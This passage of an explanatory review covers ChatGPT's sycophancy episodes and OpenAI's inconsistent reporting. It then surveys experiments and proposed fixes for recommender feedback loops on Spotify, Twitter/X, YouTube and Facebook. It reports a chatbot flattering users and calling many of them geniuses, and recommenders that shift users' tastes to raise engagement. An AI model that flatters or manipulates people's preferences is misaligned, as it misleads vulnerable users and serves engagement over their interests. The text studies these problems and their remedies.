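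OpenAI has also not reported on sycophancy consistently. *GPT-5.6* (2026), its system card for the default models that ChatGPT received in August 2026, has no section on it. The card does report that in simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI saw no such decline in its live tests, so it released the model and promised to investigate the mismatch. As in April 2025, OpenAI relied on live results to launch a model despite a warning, but this time the live tests looked for undesirable replies, not just for replies that people liked.

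OpenAI still has commercial reasons to please users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned staff that the safer GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users, and that an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, citing the Journal, reports that a later memo from Altman called for "better use of user signals". That could mean better safeguards around the signals or more training on them.

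### What the complaints caught

OpenAI withdrew HH largely because of a kind of user feedback that its ratings hadn't captured. A thumbs-up applies to one answer, and someone who is told that their idea is brilliant has little reason to object, especially as the praise may be deserved. The problem was the pattern across users, which no single rating could show. Once people posted their conversations publicly, anyone could see that ChatGPT was calling a great many people geniuses.

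Some users of X and Reddit also tested the model with deliberately ridiculous questions. To Vima reports that one asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT replied that they might be closer to it than they realized. These users were in effect testing for sycophancy, which OpenAI had no test for. They also explained in words what was wrong. Repetition may also have contributed, since users who liked a compliment on Friday could have found it grating by Sunday. OpenAI's remark about how interactions change over time fits this explanation, but the company published no ratings from that weekend that could be used to check it.

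The complaints don't prove that most users disliked HH. If one in a thousand weekly users had objected, that would have been 500,000 people, enough to flood social media with complaints while the average rating stayed high. People who post about AI models are also unusual, and may be better than most users at recognizing flattery and quicker to resent it.

Users don't always ask for less sycophancy. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users objected so strongly that the company soon restored the old model for paying subscribers. Some of these subscribers had told the company that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth, and OpenAI (2026) says their feedback directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Warmth isn't the same as flattery, and OpenAI now lets users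 adjust warmth separately. Still, four months after public complaints helped remove a sycophantic model in April 2025, they helped bring back a model with a similar reputation.

Complaints are an even weaker safeguard for people who believe what the chatbot tells them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH was live for only a few days, so it can't account for harm that continued through the spring and summer. GG was the default again for much of that time, and its less obvious flattery had not drawn comparable complaints.

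## Field experiments and audits of recommenders

Recommenders have chosen people's music, videos and news for years, whereas ChatGPT's users had the April 2025 update for only a few days. Researchers have run large experiments on several recommenders, mostly to test whether they narrow what people consume, whether feeds match what users say they want, and whether feeds change political views.

### Variety on Spotify

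In spring 2019, Spotify added a shelf called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of its app's home page. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) compared two versions of the shelf over two weeks, among 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on Spotify. For one group, a neural network filled the shelf with ten podcasts based on each person's music history and demographic details. The other group saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their own age, gender and country.

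Personalization raised podcast streams by 28.9%, from about 77 to 99 per 1,000 users. All of the increase came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. Those who would have listened anyway streamed slightly fewer podcasts.

To measure variety within one person's listening, the researchers used Shannon entropy over Spotify's 13 podcast categories:

$$H=-\sum_c s_c \ln s_c$$

where s_c is the share of the person's streams in category c. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0, and someone who splits their streams equally between comedy and true crime scores 0.69. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower with personalized recommendations. Between listeners, variety rose. A measure of how far each person's mix of categories was from the group's average went up by 6.0%, and less popular podcasts received a larger share of all streams.

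Personalization also changed who became a listener, and a newcomer who plays one episode usually scores 0 for variety, so the drop in individual variety doesn't cleanly measure a causal effect. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect for people who would have listened with either shelf, and still found a drop. That estimate assumes that age, gender and account age are enough to identify such people. These listeners also streamed a little less with the personalized shelf, which left them fewer chances to reach a second category.

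The rise in variety between listeners depends heavily on the comparison. People of the same age, gender and country in the comparison group all saw the same ten podcasts, so almost any personalized list would have made listeners less alike. Holtz and colleagues cite a 2019 field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which introducing a recommender had roughly the opposite effect. Individual variety held steady or rose and overall variety fell, as in the diversity paradox. Both results can be right, because a recommender may make people more alike than if they had chosen on their own but less alike than if they had all picked from a bestseller list.

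Personalization also lowered variety by 3.3% in streams that began outside the home page, such as in search or the user's own library. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that recommendations may affect preferences. A simpler explanation is that someone who finds a podcast on the personalized shelf can play the next episode from their library. Once the test ended, the differences between the groups shrank quickly, and some disappeared. Spotify gave everyone the personalized shelf in late May, so comparisons after that date mean little. But the differences had already begun to fade before then, which suggests that two weeks of recommendations caused little lasting preference drift.

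Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, looked at a longer period, though mostly without random assignment. They used the listening histories of more than 100 million people, and a measure of variety that takes account of how similar the songs are. By entropy or the Gini coefficient, a person who alternates between two Beatles songs is as varied as one who alternates between a funk song and a Gregorian chant. Anderson and colleagues instead placed every song in a 40-dimensional space, where songs that often appear in the same playlists are close together, and calculated

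$$GS(u)=\frac{1}{\sum_j w_j}\sum_j w_j\cos(s_j,\mu)$$

Here w_j is the number of times user u played song j, s_j is the song's position, and μ is the average position of everything the user played. The score is 1 if all the songs point in the same direction and about 0.71 for two equally played songs at right angles, so a lower score means more varied listening.

Nearly everyone's listening on Spotify was more varied when they chose the music themselves than when a playlist or radio algorithm chose it. People whose listening became more varied between July 2018 and July 2019 also moved away from algorithmic listening. Neither finding shows that recommendations narrow taste because, as the researchers acknowledge, people may use a radio station when they want more of the same and search when they want a change. The researchers also counted playlists made by Spotify's editors as algorithmic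 listening, so the comparison isn't purely between people and software.

Listeners' scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between scores a year apart. This does not rule out drift, because the researchers ranked each person against others who listened about as much. If recommendations had narrowed everyone's listening by the same amount, the ranks would not have changed.

At the same level of activity, listeners with varied tastes were also up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify within a year, and those using the free version were up to 35 points more likely to start paying. These are correlations too, and a love of music could explain both the variety and the loyalty. But in a one-week randomized test on 540,000 free users, ranking the songs in a playlist by similarity to the user's taste, instead of by popularity, raised streams by 26% for people with narrow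 tastes and by 10% for people with broad ones. A team that chose between the two rankings by total streams in a short test would be basing its choice mostly on the listeners with the narrowest tastes.

Other evidence from music streaming also points in different directions. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) reports that people played a wider range of music after they started using Spotify, which by itself makes any two people's listening more likely to overlap. The paper adjusts for this and finds that their listening became less alike, an effect that grew over time and was stronger for heavy users. This is the effect of the whole service, including its huge catalogue, so the recommender's share is unknown. *Follow the guides* (2021) separates algorithmic recommendations from editors' recommendations and reports that they can push variety in opposite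 directions, depending on the kind of listener. Because the results depend so much on the listener and the comparison, an average effect of recommenders on variety wouldn't be very informative.

### Clicks and stated wishes on Twitter

In a February 2023 audit of Twitter's algorithm, Milli, Carroll and colleagues looked for distortion by asking 806 users which tweets they wanted to see (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent looking at a tweet.

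A browser extension saved the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order, without first scrolling through either timeline. The table gives the difference between the algorithm's selection and the newest tweets, in standard deviations:

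| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents after reading | – | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's A/B tests had found that its algorithm made people spend more time on the platform than a chronological timeline did. But when asked, users valued the algorithm's political tweets less than the ones they would have seen in chronological order. For political tweets, engagement was therefore a poor guide to what users said they wanted.

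Across all tweets, however, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, so the result doesn't support the broader claim that engagement ranking gives people a feed they dislike. Most people don't use Twitter only for politics, and the algorithm may well have been good at finding jokes and sports news. Users' stated preferences aren't a neutral standard either, since they favoured tweets from the users' own political side.

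The audit captured single moments, so it can't show whether the anger had grown over repeated rounds of training. A ranking model trained once on engagement data would also favour angry tweets if angry tweets get more replies. The comparison may understate the algorithm's influence, because the algorithm also affected the chronological timeline. As Milli and colleagues point out, people follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and users may learn to write the kind of tweets it promotes. Both effects would make the two timelines more alike.

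### Feeds and political attitudes

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, in which video recommendations had little effect on participants' views. The experiments tested the best-known fear about recommenders, that they lead people step by step to more extreme views. The researchers built their own video site, took its recommendations from YouTube, and altered them to create either a filter bubble or a "rabbit hole" of increasingly extreme videos. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched for an average of 23 minutes and then answered questions about their views.

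That is strong evidence against the idea that one session of slanted recommendations changes people's politics. It can't rule out slower effects, since 23 minutes is short compared with years of daily viewing. Milli and colleagues also cite studies finding that people often reach extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests a competing explanation for why people watch extreme videos, that many of them were already looking for such material.

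The experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election lasted longer and took place on the platforms themselves. Academics working with Meta changed the feeds of consenting users. In the best-known experiment, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Others removed reshared posts or reduced posts from politically like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes. In the chronological test, the researchers measured attitudes between two weeks and three months after the experiment began.

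Participants' attitudes stayed about the same, even though the chronological feed substantially changed the amount of political content they saw and they used the platforms less. These null results are therefore hard to dismiss as failed experiments.

Experiments on X have since found some effects. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which looked for posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. Before any change to the feeds, these made up about one in ten posts people saw.

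After three days of measuring people's ordinary feeds, the extension moved hostile posts down for some participants and added more for others. Participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw 91% fewer hostile posts than their control group ended up 2.1 degrees warmer, and those who saw 23% more than theirs ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both groups moved in the expected direction, though the uncertainty is large, with one end of each 95% range within 0.2 degrees of zero. It is also odd that a much smaller change in exposure had about as large an effect.

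Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were reading, but a survey after the experiment found no lasting difference in emotions. The researchers also found no significant differences in time spent on X or in the rates of likes and reposts. This gives some hope that a platform could remove the angriest posts without losing much engagement, although a study of this size could have missed a small drop.

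Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested the algorithm that X itself was using. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 US users to stay on either the chronological or the algorithmic feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand. The researchers could therefore measure what happened when some people switched the algorithm on and others switched it off. The table gives the effect of switching, in standard deviations, compared with people who stayed on their original feed:

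| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

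The algorithm did not change party loyalty or affective polarization (hostility towards the opposing party and its supporters) in either direction. It did change opinions on current events. For example, if the raw figures follow the order in which the researchers describe the groups, 40.9% of people who switched the algorithm on had a negative view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33.4% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

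The shift appeared mostly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

The feeds may explain why the effect went in one direction. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed people more posts from political activists, far fewer from news organizations, and a larger share of conservative posts. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists, and afterwards the share of conservative posts in their chronological feeds was nine percentage points higher. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had found through it.

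This feedback loop needs no retraining. The algorithm shows an account, the user follows it, and the user then sees its later posts in whichever feed they choose. The loop could explain why switching the algorithm on changed opinions while switching it off did not. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but could not adjust for unrecorded ones, such as a desire for control over one's feed.

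The longest of these experiments lasted six months. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave 9,386 people a browser extension that could alter their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 US election. Participants kept the platforms' usual ranking or received one of five alternatives, which promoted material such as constructive posts, reliable news or posts likely to appeal to supporters of both parties.

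Across the five alternatives, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on X rose by 0.32. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the ordinary feeds, which probably made the effects smaller.

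### Angrier feeds and unchanged attitudes

The null results and the evidence of angrier feeds mostly concern different things. Milli and colleagues measured what the algorithm selected and how people felt just after reading each tweet, while the Meta experiments measured general attitudes weeks or months later. A post can briefly annoy someone without changing their view of political opponents. Piccardi and colleagues' results fit this, since the anger they measured in the feed had gone by the final survey.

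The size of the change in exposure matters too. A chronological feed still contains hostile posts from accounts the user follows, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all such posts and moved feelings by only about two degrees on a 100-degree scale. If a smaller cut has a proportionally smaller effect, switching to a chronological feed might move feelings by less than a degree, which could go undetected even in a large study. This explanation doesn't fit their other group well, because that group reacted strongly to a modest increase in hostile posts.

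Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues suggest that the accounts users already followed may also help explain the Meta results. By 2020 most Facebook users had used its algorithmic feed for years, and a chronological feed would still have shown them the friends, pages and groups they had found through the algorithm. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it on Facebook. The best test would randomly assign new users to an algorithmic or chronological feed before they had followed anyone.

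These explanations do not make a null result evidence of harm. The simplest reading of the Meta and YouTube experiments is that feeds have little effect on established political attitudes over periods of minutes to months. Even the X experiment that changed opinions on current events found no change in partisanship or affective polarization. Effects also did not clearly grow with time. Stray and colleagues' six-month experiment produced about as small a change as the ten-day experiment did, though the two altered feeds in different ways.

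Preference drift may also be hard to detect in political attitudes. Party loyalty has many sources outside social media, including family and friends, while a taste for a podcast category or an opinion about a news story from last week has fewer. Null results on polarization therefore don't show whether recommenders change people's taste in music or videos.

### Exposure without retraining

Nearly all of these experiments changed what people saw without testing what happens when a recommender learns from their choices. The clearest example is Holtz and colleagues' experiment on Spotify. Spotify computed the recommendations before the test and never updated them, so people's choices couldn't affect those recommendations. The experiment therefore measured only how fixed recommendations affected choices.

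On X and Facebook, the platforms' systems presumably kept learning during the experiments, and each participant's clicks could have affected that person's later recommendations. But each platform's shared model learned from all its users, so a few thousand people with altered feeds would have made almost no difference to it.

In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, excess similarity between users lasted only when the recommender was retrained repeatedly. A field experiment with fixed recommendations can't test that prediction.

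A company could test the full loop by letting two recommenders learn throughout an A/B test. But if both learn from the same log, each group's choices also train the system that serves the other group. This violates an assumption of ordinary A/B tests, that a version performs the same whether or not another version is running beside it. Brennan and Lin (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias.

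Suppose a video site has one familiar video, which 50% of viewers click on, and ten new ones. One of the new videos is a hit that 80% of viewers would click on, and 30% would click on each of the other nine. Recommender A always shows the video with the best record so far, so it never tries a new one. Recommender B does the same 90% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the ten new videos at random.

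If each recommender has its own users and its own log, A stays at 50% forever. B eventually finds the hit. Its random picks earn an average of 35%, so its overall click rate becomes

$$0.9\times 0.80+0.1\times 0.35=0.755$$

In a test with a shared log, A sees the clicks that B's users gave the hit and starts showing it every time:

| | Recommender A | Recommender B | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
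| Separate logs | 50% | 75.5% | B, by 25.5 points |
| Shared log | 80% | 75.5% | A, by 4.5 points |

B's experimenting hurt its own results and helped A's. A company that relied on the shared test would keep A, which would then miss the next hit without B to find it.

*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a new recommender promotes recently published items. Users' reactions to those items enter the shared training data, so the old recommender learns from them too. The paper studies bandit algorithms, which learn by trial which option gets the best response and so must balance trying new options against repeating what works.

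Shared data can also hide the narrowing that a preference feedback loop might cause. For example, one version may steer its users towards a few popular songs. During the test, it also learns from the other group's more varied choices, which slows the narrowing. After launch, it no longer has those choices to learn from, so a slight loss of variety in the test could become a much larger one.

How much this bias matters depends on how the company retrains. Meta's week-long chatbot tests compared fixed versions, so data from one version's users could not affect the other version during a test. ByteDance's recommender updates every few minutes, so one group's clicks could affect the other group's model almost immediately. Brennan and Lin of Google found evidence of the bias in a large A/B test on a global recommender.

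### Separate training data

The most direct remedy is what Brennan and Lin call a data-diverted experiment, in which each recommender trains only on its own group's reactions. This would give the right answer in the video example. Brennan and Lin compared several designs in simulations and found that each reduced the bias somewhat but had its own drawbacks. The drawback of diverting data is that each model has less to learn from.

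That can be a serious handicap. If the video site has 100,000 views a day and gives B only 1% of them, B makes 100 random picks a day, or about ten for each new video, compared with 1,000 for each after a full launch. During the test, B could take weeks to find a hit that it would find on the first day after launch. A company could make the comparison fairer by restricting A's training data to an equally small group, but both models would then be weaker than the ones it might launch. Giving each version half of all users would solve most of this problem, but it would expose half of them to a system that might be worse.

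Even if the two groups' logs are kept completely separate, both groups still share the same catalogue. Authors and musicians respond to what succeeds on the whole platform, so if only 1% of users have a recommender that rewards calmer posts, hardly anyone has a reason to write them. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would reduce polarization more than their experiment did, partly because creators would adapt. This is a reasonable guess, but they couldn't test it with their design. To measure such effects, a company would probably have to change the recommender for a whole country or language, so that most of the audience and many of the creators are in the same group. It would then have only a few groups to compare, and the effect of an election or a popular new song in one of them could easily be mistaken for an effect of the recommender.

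## Tests of ways to correct the loop

Separate training data lets a company measure its feedback loop more fairly, but doesn't repair it. Researchers have proposed different repairs for exposure bias, missing information, poor proxies and preference drift. Companies have tested some of these repairs on millions of users, while others have worked only in simulations.

### Weighting clicks by the chance of exposure

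Suppose a music site shows song A 900 times and gets 90 clicks, and shows song B 100 times and gets 15. A recommender trained on the number of clicks would favour A by six to one. But listeners clicked on A 10% of the times it was shown and on B 15%, so the site has probably been promoting the wrong song.

Inverse propensity weighting divides each click by the probability that the site showed the item, which is called the propensity:

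$$\text{A: } \frac{90}{0.9}=100 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \frac{15}{0.1}=150$$

These are estimates of how many clicks each song would have gotten if it had filled all thousand slots. Comparing click rates gives the same answer here only if the site showed both songs to similar people. If it showed B mainly to jazz fans, B's click rate mostly reflects how much jazz fans like it. A click from a jazz fan who had a 50% chance of seeing B should count as 2, and a click from someone who had a 2% chance should count as 50.

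Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, took this method from causal inference and treated a recommendation like a drug that only some patients receive. They estimate a recommender's average error over all U users and I items from the ratings that users actually gave:

$$\hat R=\frac{1}{U I}\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{observed}}\frac{\delta_{u,i}}{P_{u,i}}$$

Here δ is the error in predicting one user's rating of one item, and P is the probability of observing that rating. The estimate is right on average if every P is correct and none is zero.

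Researchers tested the method on two sets of real ratings, using people's scores for randomly chosen items as the standard. Weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99 for songs on Yahoo, but only from 1.20 to 1.09 for coats in an online shop. The error may have fallen more for songs because the researchers estimated the probabilities used for weighting with a small sample of the random ratings, which the uncorrected recommender didn't get. In both tests, users had chosen what to rate, so the method was correcting for their selection rather than a recommender's.

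Rare exposures make the estimates unstable. If the site shows B only ten times in a thousand, each click counts as 100. At a true click rate of 15%, B gets no clicks about 20% of the time, for a score of 0, and one click about 35% of the time, for a score of 100. So B looks no better than A in more than half of cases, and its score is too high in the rest. Developers can cap the weights to steady the estimates, but this brings back some of the bias. With a cap of 20, B's score would average 30 instead of 150. The exposure probabilities used to set the weights can also be wrong, and *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* describes estimating them for exposure bias as an open problem.

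Repeated retraining adds a complication, because each round's probabilities depend on what the model learned in earlier rounds. In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) note that the recommender can calculate these probabilities from its own history, and they weight each round's data accordingly. Their method, CAFL, also covers services that never recommend the same item to a person twice. Because a film someone has already seen has no chance of appearing again, CAFL reuses that person's earlier reaction. This assumes the reaction would still be the same, which is doubtful if tastes drift.

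In simulations, CAFL predicted ratings better than uncorrected retraining did, though usually not as well as a model trained on randomly chosen items. It made users' recommendations less alike in a simulation based on film ratings, but more alike in one based on Chaney and colleagues' model. Training on random items also made recommendations more alike in the second simulation, so the loop can't have been the only cause of similarity there, and removing exposure bias won't necessarily restore variety.

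Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the Loop* that when they tried inverse propensity weighting at YouTube Music, training was too unstable for a live test, even after they capped and rescaled the weights. However, they used the predicted chance of a click instead of the chance of exposure. The two can differ greatly, so this wasn't a clean test of the standard method.

They did run a two-week live test of a related correction, with millions of daily visitors. During training, a small extra network estimated how much an item's position on the page and the user's device contributed to its clicks. They left this network out of the live recommender, so it no longer ranked items higher for clicks they had received because they were at the top. Engagement with music that was new to the listener rose 4.7%, and the least-shown fifth of items got 9.2% more impressions. But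 engagement with releases from the past week fell 3.4%. New releases by popular artists had benefited from the bias, and removing it gave the model no information about other new releases.

### Showing uncertain items

A recommender can get that information through exploration, which means deliberately showing some items whose appeal is still uncertain. One common rule gives each item a bonus:

$$\text{score}=\text{estimated value}+\alpha\times\text{uncertainty}$$

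After ten showings and one click, B's estimated click rate is 10%, give or take about 9.5 percentage points. After 990 showings, A's estimate is also about 10%, with a margin of only about one point. With α at 1, B scores 19.5% and A scores 11%, so the recommender shows B. As B is shown more, its bonus shrinks and the ranking depends more on its actual click rate.

Many uncertain items turn out to be dull, so exploration has a cost. Yi, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Online Matching*, measured it on YouTube. Their system tried out recent uploads on 1% or 2% of traffic and offered the most successful ones to everyone else. The table compares this with YouTube's usual recommender:

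| Traffic used for exploration | Satisfied engagement in that traffic | Satisfied engagement in the rest | Engagement with fresh videos in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.16% | +0.08% | +5.25% |
| 2%, with three times as many videos | −0.19% | +0.15% | +8.33% |

Averaged over all traffic, the larger version gained about 0.14%. YouTube also shuffled the exploring traffic frequently, so the same people didn't bear the downsides for long. In a test lasting several weeks, daily active users rose by 0.04%, which is a large number of people on YouTube.

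An experiment lasting a few weeks may be too short to measure the full benefit of reserving slots for new and little-known videos, because a new video needs time to find its audience. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments by Google researchers on a short-video platform with billions of users. The researchers gave the treatment and control groups separate users and videos, so that a video discovered by one group couldn't become popular in the other. In the group with reserved slots, about 50% more videos received at least 10,000 positive reactions within three months. The increase was about the same at thresholds of one million and ten million.

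Another of their experiments isolated how exploration affects retraining. They trained one model only on data from users who had received exploratory recommendations and another only on data from users who hadn't, then ran both without any exploration. Users were more satisfied with the model trained on exploratory data, and the gap kept growing over three months. This is unusually direct evidence that changing the data in a live loop can have a lasting effect.

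To test whether a larger catalogue makes users more satisfied, Su and colleagues also hid a random share of videos from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. But hiding videos at random measures the effect of the catalogue's size rather than the value of what exploration finds. *PinEqualizer* (2026) describes a better design at Pinterest. One group sees only content from before the experiment, while the other also sees new content but has an equal amount of content, chosen at random, hidden from it. Any difference in engagement then comes from the new content itself.

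*PIE* (2023) measures the effects of showing exploratory content and of training on reactions to it, both separately and together. Doing both raised the number of strong connections between users and creators by 3.5%. Showing the content without training on the reactions raised it by only 0.55%, and training on the reactions without showing the content had no clear effect. Perhaps the recommender needed to follow up on interests that a user had just revealed.

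Recent tests suggest that the choice of items to explore matters a lot. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) describes a system at Taobao that collects items the model scored highly but users never saw, and gives them another chance to be shown. Users discovered 3.5% more categories and watched 2.6% more videos to the end. Picking items at random brought no significant benefit. But a system that relies on the model's scores can't find the items that most need exploration, which are those the model wrongly scores low.

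At YouTube Music, an uncertainty bonus raised engagement with releases less than a day old by 7.75%, without significantly changing overall engagement. But adding the part of the model that estimates uncertainty, without using its estimates, raised engagement with these new releases by 5.3%. Much of the gain may therefore have come from a side effect on training, which Ranganathan and colleagues haven't yet explained.

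One test multiplied the scores of recently released songs. Their impressions jumped at first but returned to normal within days. The feedback loop undid the correction because other parts of the system demoted songs that people had seen and not clicked, and the ranking model learned from those unclicked impressions. Even exploration that works can go too far. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) argues that unfamiliar items can stop helping a user well before the usual performance measures collapse.

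Propensity weighting is harder to apply to a chatbot. If each word of a 200-word answer had a 50% chance of appearing, that exact answer would have a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰, and a single thumbs-up would get a weight of more than 10⁶⁰. A developer would have to weight broad types of answer instead.

*Bridging Passive and Active* (2026) describes a system that suggests ways to start a conversation and learns from what users type themselves as well as from their clicks on its suggestions. In a live test, it showed 30.65% more distinct suggestions, and the number of days users were active rose by 0.04%. The typed messages serve partly as reference data, although earlier suggestions can influence what people type.

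### Surveys, delayed signals and user controls

A recommender that uses weighting and exploration still trains on clicks. If people click on things they later regret, reducing exposure bias may help the recommender find more of them. Companies can instead ask users what they want, as Milli and colleagues did on Twitter, and train on the answers.

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a seven-day test of training on questionnaire answers, using 5.1% of a short-video platform's traffic. Reported satisfaction rose, reported dissatisfaction fell, and people watched for longer. The longer viewing is encouraging because a company is more likely to use surveys if they don't reduce viewing time. But the questionnaire was both the training target and part of the test, much as thumbs ratings were in OpenAI's April 2025 update. A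 week is also too short to support the paper's claim of sustained value to users.

A bigger problem is that the viewers who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose 600 of 1,000 viewers are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied viewers answer and 1% of the other 400 do, the company receives 12 good reports and 4 bad ones, and concludes that 75% of its viewers are satisfied instead of 60%.

*USM* (2024) also uses propensity weighting here, basing the weights on each user's estimated chance of submitting a survey. With the right rates, the 12 good reports count as 600 and the 4 bad ones as 400. But the company doesn't know who is dissatisfied until they answer. If satisfied and dissatisfied users look alike in its data, it will give every answer the same weight and still get 75% good reports.

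Dissatisfied people may well be less likely to give feedback. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) estimated missing ratings from a chat service's logs and found that customers who hadn't left a rating had probably had worse experiences than those who had. A LinkedIn paper, *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019), acknowledges that a company often can't know how much bias remains unless it finds another way to reach the people who didn't answer.

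Random assignment doesn't remove the problem. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) explains that a new version of a product can change who responds to a survey as well as how people feel, and it puts the average response rate of online surveys below 10%. A version that annoys people into ignoring the survey could get a better average score. People who have left the service can't answer at all, and *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) describes how these departures can bias both short live tests and training data.

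A company can collect delayed signals without asking users to fill in a form, for example by checking whether they return the next month. At Chai, this measure gave different results from conversation length. But a return visit doesn't show which of several hundred recommendations led to it, so it is a poor guide to what the model should change.

As a compromise, Su and colleagues counted the daily users who had at least one interaction that a model predicted they would rate as satisfying in a survey. That number rose steadily in a six-week test of an exploration method. The predictions cover every user, but they can reproduce the bias of those who answered the survey. A recommender trained to maximize predicted satisfaction could also learn to exploit the model's errors.

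Training on later outcomes also brings back the incentive to make users easier to please, which Krueger and colleagues studied, so this correction for distortion can make preference drift worse.

User controls let people state preferences that their clicks don't show. *Exploration on Demand* (2025) lets users decide whether they want exploratory recommendations. In its test, a language model standing in for users preferred exploration in 61% to 73% of comparisons for people with long histories, but not for people with short ones. This is weak evidence because a language model's choices can't establish whether people would use the control or be happier with the results. OpenAI gives ChatGPT users a similar control over the chatbot's warmth. In both cases, the company still chooses for people who never open the settings.

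### Penalizing changes in taste

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues try to predict, before a company releases a recommender, how it would change its users' tastes. They train a model on logs of what users saw and chose. The model uses each user's history to estimate their current tastes and predict their next choice. The researchers then let the new recommender interact with users simulated by this model and observe how their tastes change.

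To judge the result, they compare it with two changes they consider fairly safe. One is no change at all. The other is the change that would occur if the user saw random recommendations, which they call a natural preference shift. The recommender then trains on the sum

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(u_t)+\nu_1\,\hat r(u_0)+\nu_2\,\hat r(u_t^{\text{random}})\big]$$

where r̂(u) measures how well the chosen item matches tastes u. The three terms use the user's current tastes, original tastes, and predicted tastes under random recommendations. The numbers ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the last two count.

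Suppose both are 1, and a recommender has turned a folk fan into a country fan. A country song might score 0.9 on current tastes, 0.2 on original tastes and 0.3 on natural ones, for a total of 1.4. A folk-country song that scores 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 would win with 1.9, even though the user would now enjoy it slightly less.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose tastes gradually moved towards whatever they expected to see. The scores are totals over a simulated user's whole history:

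| What the recommender optimized | Match with current tastes | Match with original tastes | Match with natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement plus both safeguards | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Optimizing for long-term engagement changed users' preferences so much that their choices no longer suited their original tastes at all. The safeguards prevented this but cut engagement by about 30%. The researchers call this reduction slight, but few companies would agree.

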